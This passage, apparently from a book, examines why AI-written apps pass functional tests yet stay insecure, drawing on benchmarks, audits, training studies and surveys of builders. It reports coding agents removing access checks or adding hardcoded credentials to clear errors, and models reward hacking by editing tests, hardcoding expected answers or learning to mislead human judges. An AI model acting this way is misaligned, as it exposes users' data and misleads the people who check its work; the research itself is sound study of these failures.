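If the argument so far is right, software can pass thorough tests of its features and still be insecure. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called SusVibes, a fixed set of 186 tasks for comparing AI systems. Each task has one set of tests for whether the feature works and another for whether it is secure, so the prediction can be checked directly.

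The team started with more than 20,000 records of vulnerabilities that open-source developers had found and fixed, and kept those where the developers had also added tests. For each one, they went back to the version of the software just before the fix and had an AI remove the whole feature that contained the flaw. A second AI, told not to mention security, then wrote a request for the missing feature. The final tasks come from 100 projects written in Python.

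A coding agent, an AI that can read files, write code and run it, received the request along with the rest of the project and had to rebuild the feature. A typical reference solution was 175 lines long. The agents also got one general reminder to follow good security practice, which is slightly more help than they would get from someone who never thinks about security.

Zhao and colleagues kept a task only if the developers' original, vulnerable version passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, while their repaired version passed both. Each task had an average of 66.9 functional tests and 3.5 security tests. The functional tests did not distinguish the vulnerable version from the repaired one in any of the 186 tasks, so the likelihood ratio of "it works" is 1 for these pairs. Because the team selected tasks for this property, the result doesn't show how common such cases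 are, but the tests were far more thorough than a builder clicking through a preview.

The AI results show the same split between working and secure code. SWE-agent with Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet built the most working features, passing the functional tests on 57.0% of the tasks. It passed both the functional and security tests on 11.8%. Of its 106 working features, 22 were also secure, or about one in five.

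Zhao and colleagues tested twelve combinations of agent software and model, which on average produced a working and secure feature in about 8% of the tasks. Between about 14% and 41% of the working features were secure, depending on the combination. The combination with the highest share got only a fifth of the features working, so success at making features work did not predict security here. The comparison is rough because each combination solved a different set of tasks. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may score differently.

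Two of the insecure solutions show how hard the flaws were to notice. In one, an agent had to write the password-checking function for Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The secure version still runs a check when an account has no usable password, so that every attempt takes about the same time. The agent's version returned immediately in those cases, so an attacker could work out which usernames exist by timing the replies. This leak does not fit neatly into the definition of a safety property, because no single reply contains anything forbidden and the attacker learns something only by comparing replies.

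The other agent had to rebuild code that keeps people signed in to a website. Its version recorded when each session began and how long it should last, but never checked whether the session had expired. Someone who had copied a user's sign-in cookie (the small file that keeps her signed in) could have used it months later. The user would at most have noticed that she rarely had to sign in.

Every task in SusVibes comes from a feature that human developers first wrote insecurely, so it concentrates on places where it is easy to go wrong. The one-in-five figure therefore doesn't estimate how often AI-written features in general are secure. Zhao and colleagues go too far when they suggest that users who accept code once it passes functional tests will introduce a vulnerability around 80% of the time, since that rate holds for tasks like these but not necessarily for others.

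The results also cannot show whether AI writes less secure code than people. The team deliberately chose human first attempts that had failed the security tests, so the original developers would score 100% for function and 0% for security on this benchmark. Comparing those scores with Claude's would not show which is the better programmer.

The security tests have limits too. They mostly check for the one kind of flaw that the developers had fixed, so a solution that passes may have others, and the true share of secure solutions could be lower than reported. A test can also be too strict and reject a secure solution because it differs from the developers' own. Five software engineers reviewed the tests for this problem, and the team revised or dropped those that failed the review, which left 186 of the 200 tasks.

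Deng and colleagues raise a different objection, which is that agents in benchmarks of this kind add features to established projects, within an architecture that people designed. The physiotherapist's AI had to decide for itself how her app would be built and what the database would trust, so the SusVibes results could be better or worse than hers. Agents did worse on SusVibes tasks that involved several files. On the 130 tasks that needed changes to one file, SWE-agent with Claude produced 87 working features, 20 of them secure. On the other 56 tasks, it produced 19 working features, 2 of them secure. Whole apps have many files, but 19 features are too few to conclude much from.

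### Rules that nobody stated

SusVibes deliberately leaves security out of its requests, and builders do the same without meaning to. Deng and colleagues use "hidden security rules" to mean requirements that an app must meet to be safe but that the builder's request does not mention. They attributed 658 of the 1,186 flaws in their study (55.5%) to violations of such rules, far more than to any other cause. They rated 58.21% of the 658 as high or critical severity.

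An app should never store passwords as its users typed them. It should store a scrambled version, called a hash, from which nobody can easily recover the original. When a user signs in, the app scrambles what she types and compares the result with the stored hash. Signing in looks the same if the app stores the passwords themselves. The difference appears only if somebody steals the database, because a thief who finds unscrambled passwords can use them, and some will also open people's email accounts.

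An app must also not treat text from outside as part of its own code. In one of the audited apps, the AI had written code that put a reply from another service straight into the web page. The page displayed ordinary text correctly, but if the reply contained program code, the visitor's browser would run it. The AI had left out a step called escaping, which makes the browser display the text instead of running it. Escaping usually makes no visible difference to ordinary text.

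OWASP SAMM's *Requirements-driven Testing*, part of a guide to secure software development, distinguishes positive testing, which checks that an app's protections meet the stated security requirements, from negative testing, which looks for flaws by misusing and abusing the app. The physiotherapist stated no security requirements, so a positive test would have nothing to check against. A negative test could expose what she left out, but somebody has to imagine the misuse, and she is no better placed to do that than she was to state the rule.

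The 55.5% figure depends on judgement, because two of the researchers labelled each flaw after looking at the code, its history and any comments in it. Their first labels agreed well, but some builders may have given the AI a rule that it ignored and that left no trace in the project's files. Flaws with no other visible explanation might also have been counted in the 55.5% by default.

Another reason to expect so many hidden rules among the flaws is that the audit covered published apps, whose builders had already had a chance to complain about any problem they could see. Deng and colleagues noticed this with hallucinations, many of which break the app, so builders get them fixed during development. One surviving hallucination was a call to an encryption function that does not exist. The call failed, other code caught the error, and the app kept storing its secrets without effective encryption.

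## What happens when AI work is corrected or trained only on whether it works?

When the physiotherapist sees a fault in her app, she asks the AI to fix it and keeps the new version if the fault has gone. Over dozens of such corrections, she decides which code stays by whether the app seems to work. A correction can remove a protection that was already there, leaving the app less safe than the first draft. If her only limitation were that she couldn't see security flaws, the corrections would leave the app about as safe as it was.

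Suppose the AI did write the rule that lets patients read only their own appointments, but made it compare the wrong two numbers. A patient signs in and gets an error message instead of her booking. The physiotherapist pastes the message into the chat and types "fix it". The AI could correct the comparison or delete the rule, and deleting it is simpler. The physiotherapist would accept either fix, because the booking appears both ways.

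### Fixes that remove protections

Deng and colleagues call flaws of this kind "function-fix side effects". They attributed 100 of the 1,186 flaws in their audit to these side effects and rated 77% of the 100 as high or critical, compared with about 66% of all flaws. Most of the 100 were failures of access control. In one app, the Supabase sign-in service returned an error, and the AI got around it by adding a second way to sign in, with fixed credentials written into the code. This restored the builder's access to her app but also let anyone who found the credentials sign in.

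Another 174 flaws came from what the team calls "demo-oriented design", in which the AI chooses an insecure mechanism from the start because it is good enough for a demonstration. For example, one app used the browser to store tokens for its users' accounts on another service. Its "encrypt" function only converted them to base64, a standard encoding that anyone can easily reverse, and was marked in a code comment as being for a demo. Nobody had reported an error, so this flaw didn't come from a correction. The builder could check only whether the app ran and looked finished, and it did both.

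These two causes account for 274 flaws, or 23.1% of the total. The audit counted only the bad fixes, not the thousands of harmless ones, so it can't show how often a request to fix something introduces a flaw. Still, when the team later gave an agent some of the original tasks again, the agent reintroduced function-fix flaws in 13 of 27 runs under ordinary conditions, the highest rate for any cause tested.

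A bad fix can also spread. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that every leading coding agent it tested copied flaws from a project's existing code into new code, and did so more often when asked to follow the project's conventions. When the agents later reviewed the code, they identified the flaws they had introduced 69.9% of the time on average. So if the AI bypasses sign-in on one page of the clinic's app, it may do the same on the next page, even though it would probably recognise the problem in a review.

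### Does repeated revision make code less secure?

An audit covers only the finished app, but researchers can run an experiment to track how a program changes with each revision. For *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with ten pieces of code that scanning tools and expert reviewers had judged free of vulnerabilities. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, revise each piece ten times in a row, with no human changes in between. They repeated this for each of four kinds of request (more speed, more features, better security, or just better code), producing 400 revised versions.

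The average number of flaws per version rose from 2.1 in the first rounds to 4.7 in rounds three to seven and 6.2 in the last three rounds. Requests for features led to 158 distinct flaws, and requests for better security led to 38. In one series, when asked for more speed, the model removed a check that kept the program within its allotted memory.

The design exaggerates the danger, however. Code that starts with no known flaws can only stay the same or get worse, whereas the same model might have improved flawed code. The programs also became more complex over the rounds, and more complex versions had more flaws. The most quoted result, a 37.6% increase in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds, appears only in the paper's abstract. It can't be an increase over the original code, which had none, and the paper doesn't give the baseline.

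In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on 24 small programs. After ten rounds with GPT-4o, an automated scanner found more flaws than at the start in 43.7% of the series. With GPT-5-Nano, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, the share was between 4.2% and 10.5%, but this count included only high and critical flaws, so it doesn't show that these models are safer. The average number of these serious flaws barely changed over ten rounds, and fell slightly for two of the three models, so a steep decline in security is not inevitable.

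The same paper also tested a version of the experiment in which the only condition for keeping a revision by GPT-5-Nano was that the program still passed its tests. Another AI, Claude Opus 4.5, then looked for security problems that the scanner would miss, such as the deletion of a function that validated visitors' input. These hidden problems increased in 22.9% of the series with the test requirement and in 12.5% of those with no requirement.

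That is weak evidence that outcome-only feedback makes things worse. The percentages correspond to 22 and 12 series out of 96, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance, and the judge was an AI. The experiment is stronger evidence that requiring a program to pass its tests didn't protect its security.

A larger comparison supports the same conclusion. In *When Talk Isn't Code*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 15 models write four kinds of network software. In one condition, the model had a single attempt and no tests. In the other, it could run a few tests of the program's features while it worked, and had up to three rounds of repair if any failed. The researchers then attacked the programs.

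| Type of program | Successful attacks without tests: median model (range) | Successful attacks with feature tests: median model (range) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Looking up internet addresses (DNS) | 24% (10–33%) | 26% (15–37%) |
| Reassembling data that arrives in fragments | 2% (0–9%) | 0% (0–88%) |
| Forwarding web requests (HTTP) | 0% (0–25%) | 0% (0–42%) |
| Firewall | 0% (0–0%) | 0% (0–17%) |

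For the typical model, the tests made almost no difference to security, but the worst results got worse for all four kinds of program. The 88% came from a model called Kimi-2.6, whose three programs for reassembling fragments passed every feature test but let 22 of the 25 attacks with a clear outcome succeed. The programs put the fragments in order and joined them without checking for overlaps, although the model's instructions included a rule about overlaps. An attacker can exploit this because different programs will reconstruct different data from the same overlapping fragments.

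Li and colleagues suggest that repairing code to pass tests can introduce new weaknesses, and give another model's web-forwarding programs as an example. But all the programs written with tests passed them the first time the researchers checked, so none went through the formal repair rounds. The models may have revised their code earlier, while running the tests themselves. Some of the extreme results could also be bad luck, since each rests on only three programs.

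Feedback about function can appear to improve security. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports 58 cases in which a program's security result improved after feedback from tests. In 48 of them, the program also worked better than before, and 30 of those 48 hadn't built at first, which automatically counted as insecure. The other 10 programs became more secure without any gain in function. The procedure also rejected repairs that broke a security test the program had already passed, so the feedback wasn't only about function.

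Results are better when the feedback covers security directly. In *Does Fixing Break Security?*, Agyekum and Santos (2026) repeatedly sent the results of automated security checks back to the model that had written configuration files for cloud services. The average share of checks passed rose from 73.2% to 83.4% after four rounds of repair. But in 13.8% of the runs, a check that had passed later failed, or 3.3% excluding cases where it failed for only some of the parts it applied to. More than a third of these failures disappeared in a later round.

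*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) describes a method that goes further by attacking each new piece of code and showing the agent any attack that succeeded. The method raised the security scores of every combination of agent and model tested on SusVibes, the benchmark with separate tests for function and security, and the features mostly kept working. So repeated correction alone doesn't seem to be the main problem. It matters more whether the feedback covers the property people care about, and the physiotherapist's "fix it" covers only what she can see.

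The way an AI edits code may also matter, but neither small edits nor complete rewrites are clearly safer. *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (2025) found that models' code was less correct and less secure when they wrote only the changes to a program instead of rewriting the whole program. But in the study of cloud configurations, the rounds that broke a security check changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 in other rounds.

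### Training a model on test results

AI developers use a similar kind of feedback to train the models. A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model so that continuations with a high score, or reward, become more likely. For code, the model receives a task and writes several solutions. Software runs a set of tests on each solution and might give it a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The training program then adjusts the model to make solutions like the successful ones more likely, and moves on to the next task.

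The tasks often come from the history of real software projects. As *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains, researchers find a fault that human developers once repaired, restore the project to how it was before the repair, and ask the model to fix the fault. The reward depends on hidden tests that failed before the developers' repair and passed after it. These tests are used as a proxy for correctness, so training makes any behavior that passes them more likely, whether or not the repair is correct.

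A simplified model shows what this can do to properties that the tests don't cover. Suppose that each round of training discards the solutions that fail and teaches the model to produce secure and insecure solutions in the same proportions as among those that passed. After n rounds,

odds of an insecure solution = starting odds × (pass rate of insecure solutions ÷ pass rate of secure solutions)ⁿ.

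Suppose half the solutions are insecure at the start. If secure and insecure solutions pass equally often, the insecure share stays at 50% however long the training lasts. If insecure solutions pass 80% of the time and secure ones only 60%, perhaps because their extra checks sometimes block a legitimate request, the insecure share rises to 57% after one round and 81% after five. If the pass rates are swapped, it falls to 19% after five rounds.

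These numbers are invented, and real training is much messier. But the ratio in the formula is the inverse of the likelihood ratio for a working app. When the ratio is close to 1, the physiotherapist learns little from a test booking. In training, however, even a ratio slightly above 1 can gradually change the model, because each round builds on the one before. None of the studies described here measured this ratio for the tasks that AI companies use, so it isn't clear whether training on tests makes code more or less secure overall.

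### Reward hacking in coding models

Sometimes a model gets the reward without solving the task, which is a form of reward hacking. *Coding or Cheating?* lists several known methods. The model can change or delete the tests, write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers, or make the program stop early and report success. The paper investigates another method, in which the model recovers the developers' own fix from traces the researchers accidentally left in the project.

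*Countdown-Code* (2026) shows that a model can carry this behavior over to new tasks. The researchers trained models on a task designed to allow cheating, then tested them on HumanEval, a standard set of programming exercises. The reward hacking rate of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, rose from 4% before training to 41% afterwards. During training, models had learned to override the program that checked their answers, but on HumanEval they wrote the expected answers to the visible tests into their code. The models had therefore apparently learned something more general than one trick.

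Teaching a model good principles beforehand may not be enough to stop this. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers first trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to follow written rules or values, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks where cheating was possible. They measured the effect with tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. The earlier training did not prevent reward hacking.

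Both experiments used fairly small models and tasks chosen because they were easy to exploit, so they show what this kind of training can do rather than how often the best commercial models cheat. The results also apply only loosely to vibe-coded apps. A builder has a fair chance of noticing a booking page that works only for the examples in a test, because it will fail on her own bookings. A missing access rule is harder to notice, and a model can leave one out without cheating if no test in its training depended on such a rule.

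### Training on human approval

Replacing the tests with human judges doesn't solve the problem if the judges also miss flaws. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Since people can't rate every answer, developers usually train a second model to predict the ratings and use its predictions as the reward.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects the people who judge the answers. Because they had too few human ratings of programs to train a rating model, they first watched how people checked programs. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This reward agreed with human ratings almost as well as the raters agreed with one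 another.

Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering then judged programs from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it and write their own tests. Their approval rate was 14.3 percentage points higher for the later programs, although the share of correct programs had barely risen. Their judgements were wrong 45.7% of the time for the later programs, compared with 31.3% for the earlier ones. They were also 18.3 percentage points more likely to approve an incorrect program if it came from after the training.

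The trained model's incorrect programs more often passed every test the students thought of. They were also harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors people look for. Feedback based only on outcomes had therefore made the programs harder to judge without making them much better.

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. It used small models from 2023, and its programming reward only imitated human approval. But the team found the same pattern in a reading test, where the reward came from a model trained on real human preferences. Evaluators accepted 46.7% of the wrong answers before that training and 70.2% after it. The student programmers could read code, and a builder who can't would have to rely even more on the kind of simple test that the model had learned to pass.

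### Judging the steps as well as the result

One alternative is process supervision, which judges or rewards the steps of a piece of work as well as its result. *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) compared it with outcome supervision, which rewards only the final answer, on primary-school arithmetic problems. Outcome supervision produced about as many right answers with less human labelling. But getting the reasoning right as well took feedback on the steps, or a reward model that approximated such feedback. Among solutions with a right answer, the share with faulty reasoning fell from 14.0% with the best earlier method to 3.4% in this study.

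Judging the steps also improved the final answers on harder problems. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) trained one model to score each step of a solution and another to score only the outcome, then used each to choose the best of many attempts at competition-style mathematics problems. Choosing with the step-scoring model gave a correct answer on 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for the outcome-scoring model. The project collected about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps, whereas checking a final answer by computer takes almost no work.

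*MONA* (Farquhar et al., 2025) addresses cheating that takes more than one step. In one experiment, a model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model can get a higher reward later by writing tests that are easy to pass. MONA instead rewards each step according to whether an overseer thinks it is a good idea, and later success adds nothing to that reward. Writing weak tests therefore doesn't increase the model's reward unless the overseer mistakes them for good ones. However, the model also can't learn from results that a strange-looking step was a good one, so it may miss strategies that work but that the overseer doesn't appreciate.

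All three methods depend on a person or system that can tell a good step from a bad one. If the clinic's AI listed its steps, the physiotherapist would probably object to "I removed the sign-in requirement so that the page loads". But she would probably accept "I switched the query to the secret key", which sounds harmless but bypasses every access rule in the database. Seeing the steps would help her catch some of the bad ones, if the AI described them honestly and in plain words. She would judge the others by whether they sounded reasonable, and a model trained on her approval could learn to make bad steps sound reasonable.

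Steps in software also depend on one another more than steps in a school arithmetic problem do. For example, moving code to another file may be harmless in itself but leave the code without a check that used to protect it. To judge that step, a person needs to understand both the change and the rest of the app.

### How similar are the two loops?

Correcting an app and training a model both select for whatever passes a visible check, and both can let other properties get worse. The sign-in bypass in Deng and colleagues' audit fits a broad definition of reward hacking, since the AI passed the builder's test without doing what she wanted. But her corrections normally change only one app, not the underlying model, while training changes how the model behaves for everyone who uses it later.

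The builder's AI may not carry a lesson over from one job to the next. *PRECEPT* (2026) studied coding agents that had just fixed a security flaw, and none of them recorded the lesson without being told to. When the researchers asked for notes, these were often too specific to the task to help much with other tasks involving the same kind of weakness. This suggests that the builder's loop doesn't gradually teach her AI to exploit her blind spots, as training could. It also means that a security expert's good correction may not help with the next app.

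The AI may remove security checks from people's apps because developers trained it to pass tests. Zhao and colleagues mention research projects that used test results as a reward for coding models, but no study has yet shown that this training causes the bad fixes. A model could have learned them from human programmers, who also switch off a protection to get past an error and publish the result. It could also be taking "fix it" literally and making the smallest change that clears the error message.

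Researchers could test this by training two copies of the same model on the same tasks, rewarding one for passing feature tests only and the other for passing both feature and security tests. They would then give both copies apps in which a faulty security check causes a visible error, ask each copy to fix the error, and count how often it removes the check instead of repairing it. They should also give the original model these apps to fix. If it removes the checks as often as the copy trained only on feature tests, that training is probably not the cause.

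## Did the builders trust the AI too much?

Overreliance means relying on an AI's output more than its quality warrants. The physiotherapist relies on her app's access rules as soon as patients store their details in it, because their privacy then depends on rules that nobody has checked. In the audit by Deng and colleagues, 64% of the apps had an access control failure. At that rate, she is relying on the AI too much, whether she thinks the rules are sound, has never thought about them, or suspects a problem and doesn't mind.

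"Quality" here means how reliable this kind of work is, not how one app turned out. If the AI got access rules wrong in only one app in a million, a builder whose app was that one would have been unlucky, but her trust would have been justified. The audits and scans found far too many flaws for bad luck to explain the failures in general. But a builder who didn't know about those results may have had fair reasons to trust the AI, so she could have relied on it too much without being foolish.

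Automation bias, a narrower idea, is the tendency to let an automated system's output replace one's own search for information. The psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) describe it in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. People with this bias miss problems that the system didn't flag, or follow its advice when other evidence contradicts it. A programmer who could read the code but accepts it because the AI wrote it fits this description. The physiotherapist mostly doesn't, because she couldn't have judged the code anyway. Parasuraman and Manzey found the bias in experts as well as novices, so expertise does not eliminate it.

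### Three reasons to skip a check

A check is worth making if the harm it should prevent is greater than its cost:

chance of a leak × chance that the check catches the flaw × harm from a leak > cost of the check.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the clinic's app has a 20% chance of leaking its records, a leak would do $50,000 of harm, and an expert would charge $500 for a review that catches 80% of such flaws. The review would prevent an average of 0.2 × 0.8 × $50,000 = $8,000 of harm, so the physiotherapist ought to pay for it. She might still skip it for any of three reasons, and we would expect builders to behave differently depending on which one applies.

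| Explanation | How the sum changes | What a check seems to be worth | What we should then see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She could not tell | The only checks she knows how to make catch 0% of these flaws | $0 | Skill makes a difference, and warnings without skill do little |
| She could have checked or asked, but did not | She thinks the chance of a leak is 0.5% | $200 | Skilled people skip checks too, and novices skip even the easy ones |
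| She had little reason to care | Only $2,000 of the harm would fall on her | $320 | Builders take more care over flaws that hurt themselves |

Only the builder who underestimates the risk trusts the AI too much in the everyday sense. The other two also publish unsafe apps, but telling them that AI makes mistakes would not help much, because one needs a check that works and the other needs a reason to pay for it.

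Real builders can fit more than one row. For example, someone who cannot tell a good access rule from a bad one may also underestimate the risk because she has never heard of access rules.

### Why experience doesn't correct the estimate

People normally learn how far to trust a tool by using it. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. They add that trust can be more or less specific. A driver might trust her car's navigation to find the right street but not to predict traffic, because it has often been wrong about traffic.

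The physiotherapist can calibrate her trust in the AI's features in the same way. When the calendar offers Sunday appointments when she is closed, she learns that the AI makes mistakes about opening hours. She can't learn about access rules this way, because a bad rule looks the same to her as a good one. Her trust in the AI's security work can therefore be far too high or too low, and ordinary use of the app won't correct it.

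Her successes with features may even raise her confidence in the app's security when they shouldn't. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of success next time, after n successes and no failures, as (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). The estimate is 50% with no experience and about 95% after 20 working features, which is sensible for the twenty-first feature. If she kept a separate tally for security, that estimate would still be 50%, because she has never seen a security test succeed or fail. But if she keeps a single tally for all the AI's work, her confidence in the app's security also rises to about 95%, without any evidence about security.

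Builders don't literally use this formula, but some professionals have described a similar feeling. When Waseem and colleagues gave their AI tool a general description of an app, it added attractive features they hadn't requested, and they felt close to a finished first version. They also ran an automated security scanner on seven early vibe-coded prototypes, and it reported 970 issues. That count is rough because it comes from a single tool and the severity breakdown adds up to only 914.

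In the opinion article *AI-Generated Code Is Creating a New Kind of Safety Risk*, Ries (2026), an entrepreneur who co-founded an AI research lab, argues that better AI will make this problem worse. Ries expects that as AI becomes more reliable, people will trust it more, review its work less and go longer before they meet a failure they can't diagnose.

That leaves people worse off if reviewing declines faster than the code improves. Suppose 20% of an AI's apps would leak, programmers review 80% of them, and a review catches 80% of leaks. About 7% of the published apps then leak. If a better AI lowers the 20% to 5% and everybody stops reviewing, only 5% leak. If it lowers the 20% only to 10% and nobody reviews, more apps leak than before. The physiotherapist's own review never caught anything, so she gains from safer code even if she trusts it blindly.

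Ries also compares vibe coding with using a library, a package of code that somebody else wrote. Programmers who use a library know which part they are taking on trust, whereas vibe coders watch the app grow and lose track of how much of it they understand. Programmers who vibe code seem more likely to lose track in this way than the physiotherapist, who knows she wrote none of the code.

### Two early experiments with programmers

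An experiment can test whether using an AI makes people overconfident about security. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, most of them students, a set of short programming tasks and told them the tasks concerned security. The researchers randomly gave 33 participants access to Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, while the other 14 worked without it. Everyone could search the internet.

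On four of the five tasks the researchers analysed, people with the AI were less likely to write a secure answer. For encrypting and decrypting text, 21% of the AI group's answers were secure, compared with 43% of the other group's. For signing a message so that its recipient can verify the sender, the figures were 3% and 21%. The fifth task, in the programming language C, gave mixed results.

Yet on every task, the people with the AI were on average more confident that their answers were secure. One participant received a solution that worked but was insecure, fixed an error message, wrote tests, and submitted the solution when it passed. The participant had checked the work with some care, but only for correct results and not for security.

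These results are weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract says the AI group wrote "significantly less secure code", but when the researchers combined all the tasks and accounted for participants' experience, the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). Some of the confidence comparisons also rest on very few people. Among participants whose encryption answers were insecure, the average belief that the answer was secure was 3.5 with the AI and 2.0 without it, but the 2.0 average comes from only two people.

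People who distrusted the AI tended to write more secure code. On a task about restricting access to files, participants with secure answers rated their trust in the AI at 1.5 on average, and those with insecure answers rated it at 4.0. Distrust may not be the reason their code was safer, since people who know more about security are probably better at both writing secure code and noticing the AI's mistakes. Of the secure answers, 87% had needed significant editing, which takes skill as well as distrust.

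One participant, who reported being very weak at JavaScript, "trusted the machine to know more than I did". This was reasonable, since the AI probably was better at JavaScript. But an AI can be better than a beginner and still write insecure code, and a beginner is badly placed to notice.

Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) found a much smaller effect in *Lost at C*. They gave computer science students two weeks to complete 11 functions of a shopping-list program in C, and randomly assigned some of them to receive suggestions from a Codex model. Among the 58 who completed code for analysis, the students with suggestions produced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than the students without them. In the group with suggestions, 63% of the bugs were in code the students had written themselves, and 36% were in suggestions they had accepted.

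The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because Perry and colleagues also found no clear harm when people wrote in C. Sandoval and colleagues tested only one program in that language, which is too little to conclude that such models do not introduce new security risks. Nearly half of the 105 people who signed up for their study dropped out, and those who stayed may have been more careful than the rest.

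Both experiments used models that are now more than four years old and that completed short pieces of code, whereas current agents build whole apps. They included only people who could program. Perry and colleagues excluded anyone who could not interpret a simple loop, so the physiotherapist could not have taken part.

### How vibe coders say they check

A newer survey does include people like her. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who vibe code: 54 with no programming background, 54 novices and 54 professionals. Participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the table shows the median ratings for some of them.

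| Statement, in short | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI code looks correct but hides deeper problems | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| It is good enough for demos but not for real use | 4 | 3.5 | 3 |
| I trust it even when I don't fully understand it | 3.5 | 3 | 3 |
| I test or review it carefully before using it | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| I ask the AI to find or fix its own mistakes | 4 | 4 | 4 |
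| I sometimes give up on debugging because I can't understand the code | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Only the last row shows a difference between the groups that is unlikely to be due to chance. Non-developers were about as wary of AI code as professionals were, but they got stuck more often when something went wrong. Fawzy and colleagues call this a "perception–action gap". Many people know the code may be faulty, but whether they can do something about it depends on their experience.

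The groups also differed in how often they checked AI code. About 45% of the professionals said they always check it before using it, and the non-developers were the only group in which anyone said they never do. When Fawzy and colleagues accounted for people's habits, the labels "novice" and "professional" no longer predicted how often someone checked. The number of hours a week someone coded without AI did predict it, which suggests that practice matters more than a job title.

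The similar answers about careful testing are hard to interpret. A professional who agrees that she reviews the code may mean that she reads it, while a non-developer may mean that he clicks through the app. The questions about quality were also general and didn't mention security, so a builder who agreed that AI code hides problems could have been thinking of a calendar that breaks rather than a database that strangers can read. All the answers are also self-reported.

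The sample is also not ideal for studying published apps. Fewer than a third of the non-developers had made web or mobile apps, and 65% used vibe coding for hobbies or creative projects. Most used ChatGPT. A person who vibe codes a small game for fun has no patient records to protect, so they may be right not to check the AI's work.

The same three researchers had earlier collected first-hand reports and commentary from blogs, forums and news articles for *Vibe Coding in Practice: Motivations, Challenges, and a Future Outlook* (2025). Of the 132 passages about checking, 36% described people who skipped it, 29% described manual testing or editing, and 18% described uncritical trust. These are percentages of passages, not people, and they probably exaggerate carelessness because the researchers left out sources about experienced developers who supervised the AI closely and skipped no checks.

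Of the 114 passages about code quality, 68% described the code as fast to produce but flawed, and only one described it as looking reliable while concealing deeper flaws. Many of these builders apparently knew they were accepting imperfect work and thought the speed was worth it, which does not fit a simple story of blind trust. That may be a good choice for a prototype, but we would also expect builders to make it if they didn't suffer the consequences of the flaws themselves.

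*Building Software by Rolling the Dice* (Chou et al., 2025) found that some vibe coders relied almost entirely on the AI and never looked at the code, while others examined and adapted it. The study covered seven live-streamed coding sessions, with about 16 hours of work and 254 prompts, along with 13 videos in which people gave their opinions. Live streams can show what people do rather than what they say they do, but an audience could make them more careful or more eager to show off how little they read.

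Such studies can also miss people who build apps with AI but don't call it vibe coding. Sarkar and Drosos (2025), in *Vibe coding: programming through conversation with artificial intelligence*, searched YouTube and Twitch for "vibe coding", so they could find only people who use that label. A physiotherapist who makes a booking app in an afternoon might never use it. People who do use the label disagree about what it means. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a literature review, cites a study in which some developers equated it with leaving all the coding to an AI agent, while others still edited and inspected the code by hand.

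### Which explanation fits best?

For builders who cannot program, the best-supported explanation is that they could not tell when the AI's code was wrong. In the survey, they were about as suspicious overall as the professionals, but less able to act on their suspicion. Fawzy and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people without formal training often failed to find errors in AI-written code even when warned to look for them. If overconfidence were the whole problem, the warning should have helped more.

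Programming skill is only a partial remedy, though. In the experiment by Perry and colleagues, most of the people who worked without the AI also failed to write a secure answer to the signing task, although they could program and knew the task was about security. The physiotherapist lacks specialist knowledge that many programmers also lack.

Some builders could have checked their apps but did not. The clearest examples are the employees whose internal tools were open to anyone with the web address, because they needed no expertise to try opening the app without signing in. More than half of the professionals surveyed did not say they check AI code every time. Automation bias and misplaced confidence are most plausible among builders like these, who had the means to find at least some of the flaws.

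The builders seem less negligent about asking for help than about checking. People in all three groups of the survey tended to agree that they ask the AI to find or fix its own mistakes. That is an obvious choice for someone who has no programmer friends, although the AI wrote the code and its answers may not be reliable.

The evidence that builders had little reason to care is mostly indirect. Fawzy and colleagues asked all 162 participants what would make AI-generated code easier and safer to use or trust. Reliability and correctness came up most often, while safety, privacy and risk control came up least, even though the question contained the word "safer". This may mean that participants weren't worried about strangers' data, but it fits equally well with their never having imagined that their code could expose anybody.

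The founder of Enrichlead bore the known losses from his app's flaws himself, including the use of services he paid for. He had good reason to care about the flaws but still missed them, so indifference doesn't explain his case, though it may explain others. In the two experiments with programmers, participants received a gift card or a fixed payment for taking part, and insecure code would have harmed nobody, so these studies can't show how people behave when others are at risk. A better test would ask novices to build the same app for either their own bank details or those of strangers, and compare how many in each group sought a review before publishing.

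The builders relied on the AI too much, but it is less clear that they thought too highly of it. Many non-programmers seem to believe, reasonably, that AI code often has hidden problems, but have no view about whether their own database has an access rule. Nobody appears to have directly measured the gap between people's confidence in AI code and its actual quality. Fawzy and colleagues wrote in 2026 that no study had compared the two across levels of experience.

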